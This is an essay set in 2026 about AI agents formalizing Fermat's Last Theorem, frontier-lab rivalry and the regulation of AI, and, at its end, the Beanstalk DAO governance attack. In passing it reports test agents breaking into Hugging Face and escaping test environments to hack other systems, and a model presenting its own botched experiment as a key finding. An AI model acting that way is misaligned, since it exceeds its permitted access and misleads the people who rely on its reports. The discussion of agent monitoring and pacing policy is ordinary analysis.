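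### The community project

Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, started his project in 2024 with a five-year, £1 million grant from a British research council. In his April 2026 talk *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, he explained that the complete proof runs to 2,000 or 3,000 pages, including everything Wiles relied on. Earlier formalization projects had covered a few hundred pages at most. He therefore promised only to reduce the theorem to results that mathematicians already knew in the 1980s, which the project would take as given.

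The project divides the work with a *blueprint*, a detailed plan in ordinary mathematical language with a graph showing which statements depend on which. The plan begins by reducing Fermat's Last Theorem to two simpler statements: a theorem of Wiles, which the project has to prove, and a theorem Barry Mazur proved in the 1970s, which the project assumes. Outsiders can contribute, but Buzzard thought most of the work ahead would need at least a PhD student in number theory.

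Much of the effort goes into material that other people can reuse. Buzzard and several collaborators spent most of 2025 defining a space of *automorphic forms*, highly symmetric functions that are central to modern number theory, and proving that it is finite-dimensional. The project could have assumed this result, which mathematicians knew in the 1960s, but Buzzard wanted the definitions in Mathlib.

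Definitions are slow to write because so much later work rests on them. Buzzard's example is the Riemannian manifold, a basic kind of curved space, whose definition took many months of thought, experiment and review. In an assessment for Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, Anthropic's AI model Claude writes that people also review every change to the Fermat project, and that Mathlib had more than 2,600 proposed changes open in mid-2026. The author of a definition has to satisfy other people before they will build on it, even though nobody votes on it, and those people have limited time to read it.

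In April, Buzzard was confident that by 2029 he could reduce the proof to results known in the 1980s, but he saw no way to formalize the whole proof by then. He had asked an AI system for one of the definitions he needed. Its first two attempts were wrong and its third was nearly right, but by that point he thought it would be easier to write the definition himself.

### Eleven days in August

Four months later a complete formal proof existed. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), published on 4 September, describes how Tianyi Peng, a researcher at the company, set dozens of Claude agents to work on it. The agents started in the early hours of 7 August and finished at 10 pm on 17 August. They wrote about 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib. The final proof uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems, nearly two for every minute the project ran.

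According to Anthropic's timeline, a small team launched the run, and people wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. Peng occasionally set priorities for the agents, such as finishing Mazur's theorem soon, and the agents made almost all the other decisions. The German army used this kind of central direction in 1940.

The agents also worked much faster than they predicted. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's argument, and they finished it that evening. They had expected another step to take weeks, but it took two hours and sixteen minutes, mostly because an earlier proof already contained the hard part.

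### How a shared map replaced discussion

Claude's first attempts had failed. Anthropic reports that the agents had some early success, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University lab whose members helped build the tool that solved the problem, adds that the agents duplicated each other's work. The self-organizing teams that Mieczkowski and colleagues tested had similar trouble on a far smaller project.

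The agents succeeded after the project moved to Prove2Me, a platform that Chen, Lu and colleagues describe in *Prove2Me* (2026). It keeps a shared map of theorem statements and their dependencies. Suppose an agent is trying to prove theorem T and finds that it would follow from lemmas A, B and C. The agent posts the three lemmas as separate statements and submits a proof of T that takes them as given. Lean checks that T follows from them. Any agent can then prove one of the lemmas without reading the proof of T, or split it further in the same way. Once all three lemmas have proofs, the platform marks T as proved. Nobody can edit a statement after posting it, so a proof that relies on lemma A can't fail because somebody later changed A.

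The agents could look up which tasks were open, the exact statement of each lemma and what the others had finished in the map, where otherwise they would have had to ask one another. The map served as the hub in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's count of links, although it contained no orders.

With the map, agents also no longer had to wait for their changes to be merged. In a conventional project, agents edit the same files, and a maintainer or lead agent merges their changes. One small change can force the computer to recompile everything that depends on it. Chen and colleagues write that merging had become the main bottleneck for large teams of agents.

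Agents could settle some disagreements without discussion. If an agent thinks a posted statement is false, it can submit a proof of the negation, which Lean also checks. In an earlier project on the platform, one agent built an argument on a lemma that a second agent then disproved. The first agent posted a corrected version with the missing condition, and work continued.

Some discussion remained, because Lean can't show that a statement is false until somebody has proved its negation. The Fermat agents usually checked each other's statements before trying to prove them, which caught several false ones early. According to Anthropic's timeline, a reviewing agent approved a false lemma on the last day because it had argued about one case without calculating it. Another agent did the calculation and found a counterexample before anyone had written a proof that depended on the lemma.

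Working separately led to duplication. By Claude's own assessment, about two in five of the theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement in another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Human reviewers would have objected to this repetition much earlier. The map showed the agents what was left to prove, but it gave them little reason to keep the whole project tidy.

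Solving the coordination problem did not require central direction. Chen and colleagues designed Prove2Me for strangers who bring their own agents and have no common boss, and Buzzard's community already had its own map, the blueprint. On Prove2Me, six agents running on two people's consumer subscriptions formalized a textbook on bandit algorithms, a branch of machine learning, in 13 days, producing 151,000 lines of Lean for about $400 in subscription fees. A centrally run project had earlier used 30,000 agents and about $100,000 to produce 130,000 lines from a different textbook in 7 days. The books, models and cost accounting all differ, so these figures don't show which arrangement is more efficient, but they do show that a few people with ordinary subscriptions can now do formalization on a scale that recently took a company.

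### The November repeat

In November Anthropic announced that 1,000 agents had formalized the theorem again. The run took 28.7 hours, according to Martin (2026) in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. Imperatrice (2026) rounded this to 30 hours in *1 000 agents IA et 30 heures pour vérifier un théorème*. The run was about nine times faster than the one in August. It used a third as many output tokens, the units of text that a model produces, and the proof was a seventh as long.

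This time the agents worked without Prove2Me and without a researcher steering them. One lead agent split up the work and 999 helpers carried it out. They used an ordinary shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record what they had finished. Each agent had its own virtual machine, because when 100 agents shared a single machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart after memory, disk space or processing power ran out.

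Anthropic gave the agents 60 statements to prove, the final theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it. It also gave them the definitions those statements used, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas that the August run had already proved. Choosing good milestones is a large part of planning a proof like this. The November agents also ran on a newer model. The ninefold gain therefore doesn't show how much a bigger team helps by itself.

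The AI team worked under constant supervision and still finished in little more than a day. A separate AI classifier checked every command and file edit before it took effect. A person making the same checks would have taken far longer.

### Different routes, aims and starting points

The two projects were doing different things, so comparing eleven days with five years does not show that the AI team was about 166 times faster. Buzzard is formalizing a modern version of the proof that uses 21st-century ideas, while the AI team followed a 1995 account of Wiles's original argument. The AI team also proved the older results that Buzzard had planned to assume.

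However, the AI team proved many of those results, including Mazur's theorem, only in the special cases that Fermat's Last Theorem needs. Buzzard's project aims for general theorems and definitions, which take longer to write but are useful for other proofs.

The AI team also started with a great deal of human work. It built on Mathlib, which volunteers had spent eight and a half years developing, and adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and an earlier formalization of part of the theorem. The opening step follows Buzzard's blueprint. In *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, Buzzard writes that the team's main argument covers only prime exponents from 17 upwards. The earlier formalization covers the smaller odd primes. The eleven days also exclude the failed attempts, the months spent building Prove2Me and the time spent training the model.

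Even with these allowances, the AI team was far faster at producing a complete formal proof, but very little of its advantage came from quick decisions at the top. Buzzard could also change priorities in an afternoon, but he didn't have dozens of tireless agents that could write research-level mathematics in Lean. In the terms used for Patel's automated firm, the AI team was faster mainly because of its size and intelligence. Quick decisions mattered at the level of individual agents, which could choose a lemma, prove it and move on without waiting for a person's approval.

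### What Buzzard still has to do

Buzzard responded to the news by congratulating Anthropic, explaining that he still had a job, and wondering whether the company had spent more than his £1 million. On Xena he writes that mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" new about the theorem from the formal proof, because he was already 99.9% sure that the proof was right and most of his colleagues were completely sure.

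Two of his promises to the research council remain. He has to add the basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and create an interactive document that lets people explore the modern proof. He thinks the document may be the most important part of the project and doubts that Anthropic will create it.

Claude's assessment of its own proof supports him. Anthropic published the code without comments because the agents' notes mixed mathematics with bookkeeping. More than 900 files exceed Mathlib's length limit, and many names are meaningless to human readers. The proof is also hard to maintain. When the team moved it to a newer version of Lean and Mathlib, about a fifth of the 29,511 proof files needed individual repairs. Mathlib requires contributors to understand everything they submit, including anything an AI wrote, so a person would have to work through the material and rewrite it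 before submitting it.

Members of the community consult one another about definitions so that people who have never met them can use the results years later. The fast run did not produce results that can be reused in this way. Buzzard is nevertheless excited about the AI proof, and expects similar systems to make refereeing much less painful and to reveal what mathematicians are assuming when they call a result "known to the experts".

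### A machine could check the result

Finding a proof quickly is of little use if checking it takes years. In the first year after a prize of 100,000 marks was announced in 1908, people sent in 621 wrong proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem. Wiles presented his proof in June 1993, and several mathematicians examined it for two months before one of them exposed a serious gap. Wiles needed about another year to repair it.

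A human referee who needed only an hour to check each of the AI team's 29,511 theorems, working 2,000 hours a year, would take nearly 15 years to check them all. A machine with 96 processor cores can rebuild and check the entire proof in under six hours. In the cycle model, Lean cuts the feedback time for each attempt to almost nothing, so an agent that can try a new idea every few minutes also learns every few minutes whether the idea worked. Anthropic finds this useful for new mathematics too, where Claude often writes parts of a proof in Lean to test whether it is on the right track.

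Because the proofs are easy to check, outsiders also don't have to trust the team. A "proved" label on Prove2Me is only provisional, because the platform checks each theorem separately. On the night the run finished, a Claude agent told the project's readers to wait for an independent recheck before calling the theorem formalized. The team recompiled every proof the next morning and built them all as one project the day after. Buzzard later compiled the code himself and confirmed that it proved the right theorem.

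Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of the statements with valid proofs matched their intended meaning. Fermat's Last Theorem avoids most of this problem because its statement is one line about whole numbers. If the agents had defined an automorphic form incorrectly, their proof might have failed, but any proof that Lean accepted would still have proved the theorem. In a library, a wrong definition matters even if every proof is valid, because people want to use the definitions themselves. Buzzard's community therefore spends much of its time making sure that definitions mean what they should, which Lean can't check.

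Prove2Me deals with this by limiting what people have to read. Before work starts, a person must approve the main theorem, its definitions and the milestones one by one. The agents can then add thousands of lemmas that nobody reads. People can take as long as they like to review the statements without slowing the agents down later.

The checking program can also be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean display a bogus, very short proof of the theorem as checked. The next version of Lean fixes the bug. Anthropic had also run its proof through a second checker, written independently by other programmers, which also accepted it.

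### Work without a checker

Most work has no checker like Lean. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on tasks from its own staff's work, such as planning research, analysing data and designing charts. The October round gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two leading models met 65% of the standards that Epoch applies to its employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). They did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on those that needed judgement.

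In that round, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but gave them too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Its program had run and produced numbers, and the task had no checker to reject the false conclusion, so a person had to notice the mistake.

Newer models did not solve the problem. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch's employee standard. On research tasks they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. The Fermat agents would have had to try again whenever Lean rejected a first attempt, but at Epoch a weak first attempt looked like a finished report until somebody read it. Having the models judge the reports wouldn't have been a safe substitute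 for a human reader, since they tended to prefer their own output to better human work.

A measurable score helps, but it doesn't guarantee good ideas. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training method to match one from a recent paper the agents hadn't seen. The agents could run experiments to measure their progress, and they used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Their best method achieved 15% of the human researchers' improvement.

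For work like Epoch's, adding agents mostly moves the delay from producing results to checking them. If an AI organization writes fifty research reports overnight and each takes two hours to check properly, one reader needs two and a half working weeks to find out which are good.

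## AI developers and public rules in 2026: how long a head start lasts

Companies that build AI models also use them to build the next ones. A company might gain a lasting lead this way, perhaps before any government has decided how to respond. How likely this is depends on how fast rivals catch up and how fast governments act. The events of 2026 give a rough measure of both.

These companies only partly fit the description of a centrally directed AI organization, because each still has a large human staff. But AI does a growing share of their work, and their executives can start, delay or cancel a training run without asking the public.

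### What pioneers gain and what followers gain

The standard account of first-mover advantage in business is *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), by the management scholars Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery. A pioneer can gain a technical lead by learning from experience and patenting or hiding what it learns. It can take scarce assets, such as raw materials and good sites, before its rivals. It can also win customers who later find it costly to switch.

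Followers can copy the pioneer's work for less than it cost to invent and hire people the pioneer trained. They can also wait until it is clear which technology works and what customers want, while the pioneer may already have spent its money on the wrong thing. Lieberman and Montgomery therefore don't conclude that moving first is generally an advantage.

AI companies protect their technical leads largely through secrecy. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help its competitors move faster. Some knowledge gets out anyway. Kornbluh (2026) writes in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* that Chinese labs have used tens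 of thousands of fake accounts to copy American models.

AI's scarce resources are mainly advanced chips and electricity, and a company with more revenue can reserve more of both. Switching is easier than in many industries, since a programmer can often change models by editing a setting. However, AI agents that shop for people may tend to choose whichever seller makes the first offer.

### When a lead grows

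A head start would matter far more if it became what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), calls a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate everyone else in the world. Bostrom thinks a single project is likely to gain one if AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days, but that several projects will probably get there at about the same time if it takes decades. A project with such an advantage might not use it to dominate. The United States did not take over the world during the four years it had the atomic bomb before the Soviet Union did.

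Whether a lead of a few weeks can become decisive depends on how the rivals grow. Suppose the leader is six weeks ahead of a follower, and both double their capability every three months. The leader then stays 2^(1.5/3), or about 1.4, times as capable as the follower for as long as both keep growing at that rate.

Now suppose the growth rate rises with capability, because better AI is better at improving AI. In a simple version, the follower's capability after t months is 1/(12 − t) and the leader's is 1/(10.5 − t). The follower's capability takes six months to double for the first time, three months for the second and six weeks for the third.

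| Month | Follower | Leader | Leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 1.3 |
| 9 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 4 |

At month 10 the follower is still exactly six weeks behind, but the leader's capability relative to the follower's has grown because the leader now improves much more in six weeks than it did earlier. With a three-month lead, the leader would be twice as capable as the follower by month 6 and four times as capable by month 8.

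The formula predicts that the leader will be infinitely capable at month 10.5, so the formula must stop holding before then. Chips might run out, or experiments might take too long. If these limits take hold at month 6, the leader is only a third more capable than the follower, which is far from a decisive advantage. If they take hold just before month 10.5, the leader might have a decisive advantage.

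### First place in October and November

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines the results of several tests into an index. On 3 September, its *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, 61 points, five fewer than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a new version of the index with changed tests, so its scores can't be compared with the earlier ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the new version with 58 points, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57. Google's best model, Gemini 4 Argon, had 50.

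Anthropic's lead on the new index lasted one day. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Google's next model first with 59 points. The release moved Google from eight points behind to one point ahead, though only selected users could try the model. Google stayed first for 12 days, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, which scored 65 points according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. On 17 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took second place, five points above GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

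First place passed from Anthropic to Google and back in under two weeks, though the two were nearly tied when Google took the lead. By 17 November, the index scores of both Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 had risen a point since October, so a one-point lead means little.

Which model leads also depends on the test. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, the reverse of their order on Artificial Analysis's index in September. In late November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a test of work in fields such as chip design, finance and law, and called Fable 5.2 smart but expensive.

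Even when one model has a clear lead, a cheaper one soon matches it. In November, GPT-6.2 Sol, one of OpenAI's less expensive models, scored as well as GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. Artificial Analysis had first tested Astra 75 days earlier. Customers also don't have to commit to one developer. GitHub's Copilot Fusion uses both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and on a coding index it came within two points of Claude Opus 5.5 at half the cost per task.

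The leaders are further ahead of developers who let anyone download their models. The best of these *open-weight* models trailed the leader by three points on the old version of the index and by 12 on the new one. For the new version, Artificial Analysis made the tests harder and based 60% of the index on private questions or held-out answers. The followers may therefore have seemed to catch up partly because the old tests were too easy or too familiar.

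These rankings also leave out unreleased models. If a company were extending its lead by using one for its own research, the public scores would show this late.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

METR's assessment of Anthropic matters because METR could see some of what the rankings leave out. According to Kornbluh's summary, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving roughly twice as fast as before, chiefly because AI had taken over more of the research. METR itself is more cautious, writing that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put the evidence together. Outsiders can't check most of it because of the redactions.

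Five days later the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shortened its timelines. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), every author expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless development was deliberately and substantially slowed. Their main evidence was an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research at one company, so the forecast doesn't independently confirm a general speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, collects other reactions to METR's report. Dwarkesh Patel, who imagined the AI-run Google, now expects superintelligence by 2030, but many people remain sceptical.

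OpenAI provided different evidence when it published the *pretraining loss* of its models. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it does so. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis, uses figures for 13 models tested on OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026. From February it fell by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

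Both speed-ups can be explained less dramatically. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's progress doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Anthropic's progress didn't double in speed until late 2025, and it may have got the same benefit from the same technique about a year later. Each company sped up once, so the industry as a whole is not moving at four times its old speed.

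If nostalgebraist is right, OpenAI started about a year ahead and led the field for a while, but Anthropic then overtook it. That would be a good example of a follower's advantage.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives a similar explanation of OpenAI's loss figures. On this account OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. It fixed the problem around March 2026 and then benefited from two years of ordinary human research and unused computing power all at once. gw doesn't claim to know that this is what happened, but calls it the explanation that any other has to beat.

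A lead wouldn't keep growing under either of these readings. If every company's progress doubles in speed once and then stays steady, capability doubles every six weeks instead of every three months, and a six-week lead amounts to a constant factor of 2 instead of 1.4. The lead grows only if progress keeps accelerating, as in the second formula. The evidence from 2026 shows that progress has sped up, probably in part because of AI, but it doesn't yet show that each gain is producing a larger one.

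Waiting for results also slows the process. gw cites outside estimates that a company's largest training runs take three to four months. AI researchers can test many ideas on small models in the meantime, but a company learns how good its next big model is only after training it.

### Public decisions on the same calendar

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 30 July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the break-in had forced the company to pause its model training.

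That same month, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the speed of automated AI development. It says that every company is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to coordinate a slowdown.

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The Next Web reported that it could now evaluate these models, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission had proposed the act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

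The Commission did not act quickly once it had the power. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contained and tested their models. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. An investigation doesn't force a company to change anything until it produces an order or a fine. Some lawyers argue that the act exempts this kind of testing because it is research.

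Several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. The accord is voluntary, and Kornbluh puts its description as "morally binding" in scare quotes. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

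| Starting point | What followed | Delay | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act proposed, April 2021 | EU can fine developers of general-purpose models, August 2026 | 63 months | Yes |
| Break-in, July 2026 | OpenAI pauses its own training, by 30 July | Under a month | Company's own choice |
| Break-in, July 2026 | EU reported to be planning investigations, 4 December | Over four months | Not yet |
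| Accord signed, 29 September | Safety teams and auditors due, 31 December | 93 days | No |
| Accord signed, 29 September | Minimum standards due, 31 January 2027 | 124 days | No |

The American government acted much faster when it used powers it already had. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and restrict access after officials found it had similar capabilities. All this happened within about two months in early summer, before the EU could impose fines. Switzerland's government likewise needed only a weekend to deal with Credit Suisse in 2023, because it could use emergency powers.

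Governments act at different speeds, so the usual contrast between fast companies and slow governments is too simple. Making a new law took years, and using a new power for the first time is taking months, but officials with an established power and few procedural limits took weeks.

The effect of a four-month regulatory delay depends on which growth formula is right. If capability doubles every three months, AI becomes about 2.5 times as capable while the regulator decides, whenever the regulator starts. Under the accelerating formula, the leader's capability grows by a factor of 1.6 between months 0 and 4, but by a factor of 9 between months 6 and 10. A regulator that always takes four months would then cope easily at first but later fall far behind.

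### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The main reasons were to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

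The rankings give some support to that description. OpenAI's top model gained five points on the Artificial Analysis index in 75 days, or one point every 15 days. At that rate, Anthropic's three-point lead in November equaled about 45 days, slightly more than the minimum delay. This conversion is crude, since points don't measure time and a release can raise a score by nine points at once. Still, Anthropic seems to have put a large part of its lead at risk.

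The decision also shows that a centrally directed organization can stop quickly. Anthropic needed no treaty or vote to delay the training run. But it can end the delay just as easily, and outsiders can't easily judge how much it gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody would probably expose the company if such a public promise were deceptive.

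In the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's six-week delay of one pretraining run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues during the delay, which is Amdahl's law applied to a slowdown.

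Amodei's proposal for a compulsory *waiting period* would do more. A company would have to wait before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones, which is a notice period in the terms used here. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists this kind of speed limit as one of five principles for a new law. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, with an agency able to extend the wait substantially. Anthropic will try a voluntary 14-day version.

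Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively if the rule stayed in force throughout. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They say the effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

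Both estimates depend on the same model of AI progress, so their agreement isn't strong evidence that they are right. Lifland also calls it generous to assume the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement.

The waiting period also gives a public authority time to object, a benefit these forecasts don't measure. Judging by 2026, 60 to 90 days is too short for that, because the EU needed more than four months just to get close to opening an investigation. The agency's power to extend the wait is therefore the more important part of the proposal, provided the agency can use it within the first 60 days.

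A limit could also depend on capability instead of time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, with each company crossing a limit only after it could understand and monitor its models well enough. If progress accelerates, such a limit has an advantage over a fixed wait, because a company can gain much more capability in 60 days later on than it can early on.

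In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss figures in reply. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss measures only the raw model, before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to write code and solve science problems. A company could therefore make its models more capable in that stage without getting any closer to the limit.

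### Making public authority faster

*Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei) compares AI and political institutions to the hobbits and Treebeard, a tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another of his kind. Most proposals for closing this gap in speed try to reduce how often the legislature has to decide, rather than make it decide faster.

Kornbluh wants Congress to write clear duties into law, so that an agency doesn't have to spend years interpreting vague ones. Companies would have to prove to independent testers that a model is safe, as drug makers do with a new medicine. Delays would then hurt the company, so it would have a reason to produce the evidence quickly. If a regulator had to prove that a model is dangerous, the company could keep selling it in the meantime.

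Her proposal for missed deadlines uses the same principle. An agency would have to set standards by a fixed date, and default rules would take effect if it failed. Congress did this with hazardous waste in the 1980s. If the Environmental Protection Agency didn't set treatment standards in time, a ban on dumping the waste on land took effect without another vote. A company that dislikes the default has little to gain from delaying the agency. She describes a plan from Senator Mark Kelly that would give technical and security agencies six months to publish hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires.

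Kornbluh would also let citizens and state attorneys general enforce the rules, so that one slow agency couldn't hold up enforcement. The government is slow now partly because it lacks staff and money. Kornbluh puts the budget of its AI testing centre at about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs.

In *The 30-Day problem*, an essay published by Oxford University's Blavatnik School of Government, Enow starts from the opposite worry, that democracies adopt AI too slowly. In January 2026 the Pentagon ordered its staff to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. Enow, a student at the school, writes that China could decide on a Monday to add a model to its surveillance system and have it running nationwide by Friday, while a democracy might spend months or years on privacy law, procurement and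 legislative oversight.

Her main remedy is a standing body of experts that could make technical decisions quickly within limits set by elected representatives, who would audit its work afterwards. Automatic guns on warships work similarly, firing under conditions that people set beforehand. She also proposes that laws specify the results a system must achieve instead of how to build it, and that they allow experiments under temporary rules.

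Enow doesn't think China's speed is always an advantage. She cites its Covid-tracking apps, which wrongly confined people to their homes and gave them no effective way to appeal. She credits the EU's long debate over the AI Act with producing rules on bias and transparency that faster systems lack. These examples illustrate her view but don't compare results, and the same debate delayed the EU's enforcement of its rules. The Pentagon's deadline concerns only how fast the government uses AI, so meeting it would not make the government faster at controlling AI.

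### What faster authority costs

The main objection to all these proposals is that officials who can act quickly are harder to hold to account. In Buchanan and Tullock's terms, the proposals lower decision costs but raise external costs. For example, Fortune describes the quickest public action of 2026, the American restrictions on new models, as having few rules and little transparency. A government that can suspend a dangerous model within weeks can also use that power to punish a company it dislikes or favour a competitor.

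Amodei wants the government to be able to block both the release of a model and its use inside the company that developed it, but only through a well-defined process that prevents arbitrary and secret decisions. Lifland supports this power but doubts that any process could prevent disputed decisions, because nobody can yet measure the risks well. He still prefers a government that makes mistakes to companies that judge their own products.

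Kornbluh also notes that the Supreme Court has let the president dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will, so an expert body that can act within days might follow one person's wishes. The public would then have gained speed but lost the protection that delay provided. This is why she wants the law to impose specific duties on the agency as well as on the companies, and why citizens' right to sue matters.

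Enow's answer is to check decisions afterwards, which works only when someone can reverse them. If experts wrongly approve a model whose weights anyone can download, auditors can't recall the copies later, whereas a mistaken one-month delay loses the developer a month's sales and the public a month's use. Letting a small body stop things quickly is therefore safer than letting it approve them quickly, especially if its stop orders expire unless a court or legislature renews them.

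Even a good national authority would control only the companies within its reach. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Rivals are slow to negotiate treaties, so the AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate during the pause. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

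## The Beanstalk vote: a treasury emptied under its own rules

Beanstalk, an online financial project that its users governed by vote, let emergency proposals take effect only after 24 hours, a waiting period much like the one Amodei wants for new AI models. An attacker waited out the 24 hours and then, on 17 April 2022, emptied the project's treasury. The attacker used ordinary software and no AI, but the case clearly shows how a single actor with a program can defeat a voting population.

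Beanstalk's founders launched it in 2021 to issue a digital currency, the Bean, that would trade at one dollar. It was a *decentralized autonomous organization* (DAO), a group that keeps its money and rules in computer programs and changes them by vote. The programs are stored on a blockchain, a public record shared by many computers. Members of a DAO usually vote in proportion to the tokens they hold, much as shareholders do. In Beanstalk, users earned votes, called Stalk, by depositing Beans or certain other assets.

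Anyone with at least 0.1% of all Stalk could post a proposal. An ordinary vote stayed open for about a week, but under the emergency rule a proposal could take effect after 24 hours if two-thirds of all Stalk supported it. The attacker reached two-thirds with a *flash loan*, a loan without collateral that the borrower must repay within the same blockchain transaction. If the borrower can't repay, the whole transaction is void, so the lender risks almost nothing.

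### From proposal to theft

On 16 April the attacker exchanged 73 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, for about 213,000 Beans. Depositing them gave the attacker enough Stalk to post two proposals. Proposal 19 would send $250,000 to Ukraine's official donation address. Proposal 18 was blank, according to Team Loan Rangers' *The Beanstalk $BEAN exploit* (2023), a presentation by students at Georgia Tech. It referred to a blockchain address that the attacker had calculated in advance. The attacker put a program at that address only during the attack, so voters could see the proposal for a day but couldn't read what it would do.

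The founders, three college friends who called themselves Publius, saw both proposals. At a Beanstalk town hall after the attack, they said these were the first proposals the development team hadn't known about beforehand. They had found this "very strange", but the proposals looked like the same donation posted twice, and the founders did nothing.

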